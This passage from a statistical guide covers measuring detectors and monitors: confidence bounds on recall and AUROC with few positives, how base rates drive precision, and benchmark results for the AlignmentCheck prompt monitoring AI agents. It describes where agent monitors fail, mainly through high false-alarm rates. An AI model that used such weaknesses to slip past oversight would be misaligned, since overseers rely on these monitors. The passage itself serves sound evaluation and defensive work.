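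Screening produces hard negatives, harmless messages that the rough detector scored highly, without extra labelling. In the million-message example, labelling the top 1,000 messages turns up about 990 of them. They are useful for training alongside random negatives. In a test set, the builder should report results on them separately or weight them to match their share of real traffic, or the false-alarm rate will look far too high.

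### What a few test positives can show

If a detector catches all three positives held back for testing, that is only weak evidence of high recall. A detector with recall *r* catches *n* out of *n* independent positives with probability *rⁿ*, so one with a recall of only 0.37 would still catch three out of three 5 percent of the time. The test therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that recall is above 0.37. Catching 30 out of 30 raises this lower bound to 0.90, but if the detector misses three of the 30, the bound is 0.76.

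AUROC is similarly uncertain. Hanley and McNeil (1982) derived an approximation for its variance that needs only the AUROC, A, and the numbers of positives and negatives:

variance = [A(1 − A) + (*n*₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (*n*₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (*n*₊*n*₋)

The standard error is the square root of this variance. *The Fermi–Dirac distribution provides a calibrated probabilistic output for binary classifiers* describes Q₁ as the probability that two random positives both score above one random negative, and Q₂ as the probability that one random positive scores above two random negatives. Hanley and McNeil approximate Q₁ as A/(2 − A) and Q₂ as 2A²/(1 + A).

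The table uses 1,000 negatives and a measured AUROC of 0.9.

| Test positives | Recall is above this if the detector catches all of them | Standard error of AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

More negatives don't solve the problem, because with many negatives the variance is close to (Q₂ − A²)/*n*₊, which depends only on the number of positives. With five positives, going from 50 to 1,000 negatives lowers the standard error only from 0.094 to 0.092, and a million negatives would leave it at 0.092.

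Hanley and McNeil's approximate formula for the standard error of AUROC seems reliable enough for planning. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared it with DeLong's method, which uses the actual scores, on 40 test sets for a program that predicts whether molecules will bind to a protein. The two methods agreed closely and differed most on the two sets with the fewest positives, 8 and 16, where DeLong's estimate is also unreliable. *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of a lung condition, used the formula to check whether its sample was large enough. An expected AUROC of 0.75 with 41 positives and 152 negatives gave a standard error of 0.047, or a 95 percent interval from about 0.66 to 0.84.

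Comparing two detectors on the same texts is somewhat easier, because a text that is hard for one is often hard for the other. If their errors are correlated at 0.8 and each AUROC has a standard error of 0.03, the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.02. Fifty positives would still be too few to confirm a difference of 0.02, and most gaps between the leading methods in AxBench are smaller than that.

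These figures assume that the positives are an independent, representative sample. Thirty messages from one harassment campaign provide much less information than thirty independent messages, and positives found by screening tend to be the ones that are easier to detect. Finding 30 positives by random sampling would take about 300,000 labels at a base rate of 1 in 10,000. Most builders will have to use screened positives, so the measured recall will apply only to messages like those the screens can find.

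### Why most alarms are false

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on the base rate π as well as on the detector:

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate)

Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of positives and raises false alarms on 1 percent of negatives. Among a million messages with 100 positives, it catches 90 and raises 9,999 false alarms, so under 1 percent of its alarms are correct. The table shows the precision of a detector with 90 percent recall:

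| Base rate | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms | 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |

AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, and published tests rarely use a realistic one. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven earlier evaluations of agent monitors, in which attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the test samples. Their own logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2 percent it would raise about 12 false alarms for every correct one. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) also objects to F1 because a benchmark sets its own share of positives, usually far above the share in real use. Even the AxBench test with 1 percent positives has a hundred times the base rate considered here.

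A test set doesn't need a realistic share of positives, because the formula gives the precision for any base rate. Abbasi and colleagues had earlier simulated a 2 percent attack rate by discarding most of their positives. For the logistic regression, this made the confidence interval of a related measure about two and a half times as wide as it was when they kept all the positives and weighted the results.

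The base rate is often uncertain, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against deception, recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. It also suggests checking only the interactions where a decision matters most, which can raise the base rate among the interactions checked. For example, if 1 in 50 messages that users report is harassing, a detector with 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false-alarm rate has 65 percent precision on reported messages, but this approach misses harassment that nobody reports. Acceptable precision depends on the consequences of a false alarm, since a few seconds of unnecessary review is much less serious than blocking a user by mistake.

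The number of alarms that people can review often determines the threshold. If reviewers can read 100 alarms per million messages, the detector can flag only 0.01 percent of traffic. Ordinary unlabelled messages are enough to find that threshold, because nearly all of them are negative, but the sample has to be large. A sample of 3,000 messages is too small because 0.01 percent of it is less than one message, whereas 0.01 percent of 100,000 is ten.

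The same problem affects claims about very low false-alarm rates. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* negatives, we can say with 95 percent confidence that its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/*n*, or 0.1 percent for 3,000 negatives. If the true rate were 0.1 percent, a detector with 90 percent recall would have a precision of 8 percent at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, even though it raised no false alarms in the test.

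One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors read the full text of each run and flagged none of the 825 negatives, so they reported its false-alarm rate as at most 0.4 percent. That limit guarantees a precision of at least 77 percent at an attack rate of 2 percent, but only about 2 percent at an attack rate of 1 in 10,000.

Unlabelled traffic can substitute for negatives only while a detector's false-alarm rate is well above the concept's base rate. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, counting every message as negative barely changes a measured false-alarm rate of 1 percent. But if the true false-alarm rate is 0.01 percent, nearly half of the flagged messages could be real positives, and the measured rate would be almost twice the true one. Someone then has to label the flagged messages, which takes little work compared with measuring recall, since 200 labelled alarms give a fair estimate of precision.

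### Why prompts need the same tests

A prompt needs no positives for training, but its recall and false-alarm rate are just as unknown as a probe's. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt that asks a language model whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. They ran it with two models, without training it on either of their benchmarks, and used its own rule for raising an alarm:

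| Benchmark | Model | AUROC | Recall | False alarms | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.930 | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.934 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |
| AgentDrift | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AgentDrift | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

On AgentDojo, the two models have almost the same AUROC, but one raises more than four times as many false alarms as the other. On AgentDrift, which includes many hard negatives, the other model raises more. We could not have predicted this from the prompt's wording or the AUROC, and choosing the model with fewer false alarms on one benchmark would have meant choosing the wrong one for the other. The AgentDojo figures may be optimistic, because Meta, which published the prompt, had evaluated it on that benchmark.

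Coarse rating scales create another problem, specific to prompts. The misuse benchmark paper notes that if some harmless texts get the highest possible score, any threshold that flags anything also flags all of them, so the false-alarm rate can't fall below their share of harmless texts. Suppose a prompt rates messages from 0 to 2, and 2 percent of harmless messages get the top score. If 1 in 10,000 messages is harassing, the prompt's precision can't exceed 0.5 percent, even if every harassing message gets the top score too. Using the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" as the score usually avoids such ties, but measuring recall still requires positives.

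With ten positives, a prompt can be tested on all ten, while a probe has to split them between training and testing. Cross-validation reduces this disadvantage. The builder trains the probe on nine positives, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each positive has been used for testing once. The negatives need to be split too, so that no text is in both the training and test sets of the same round.

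This estimates the performance of a probe trained on nine positives, which should be close to that of the final probe trained on all ten. The test still contains only ten positives, so the standard error of an AUROC of 0.9 is at least about 0.07. If the builder also uses these ten to choose the layer or the penalty, several settings may tie for the best score, and that score will probably be too high.
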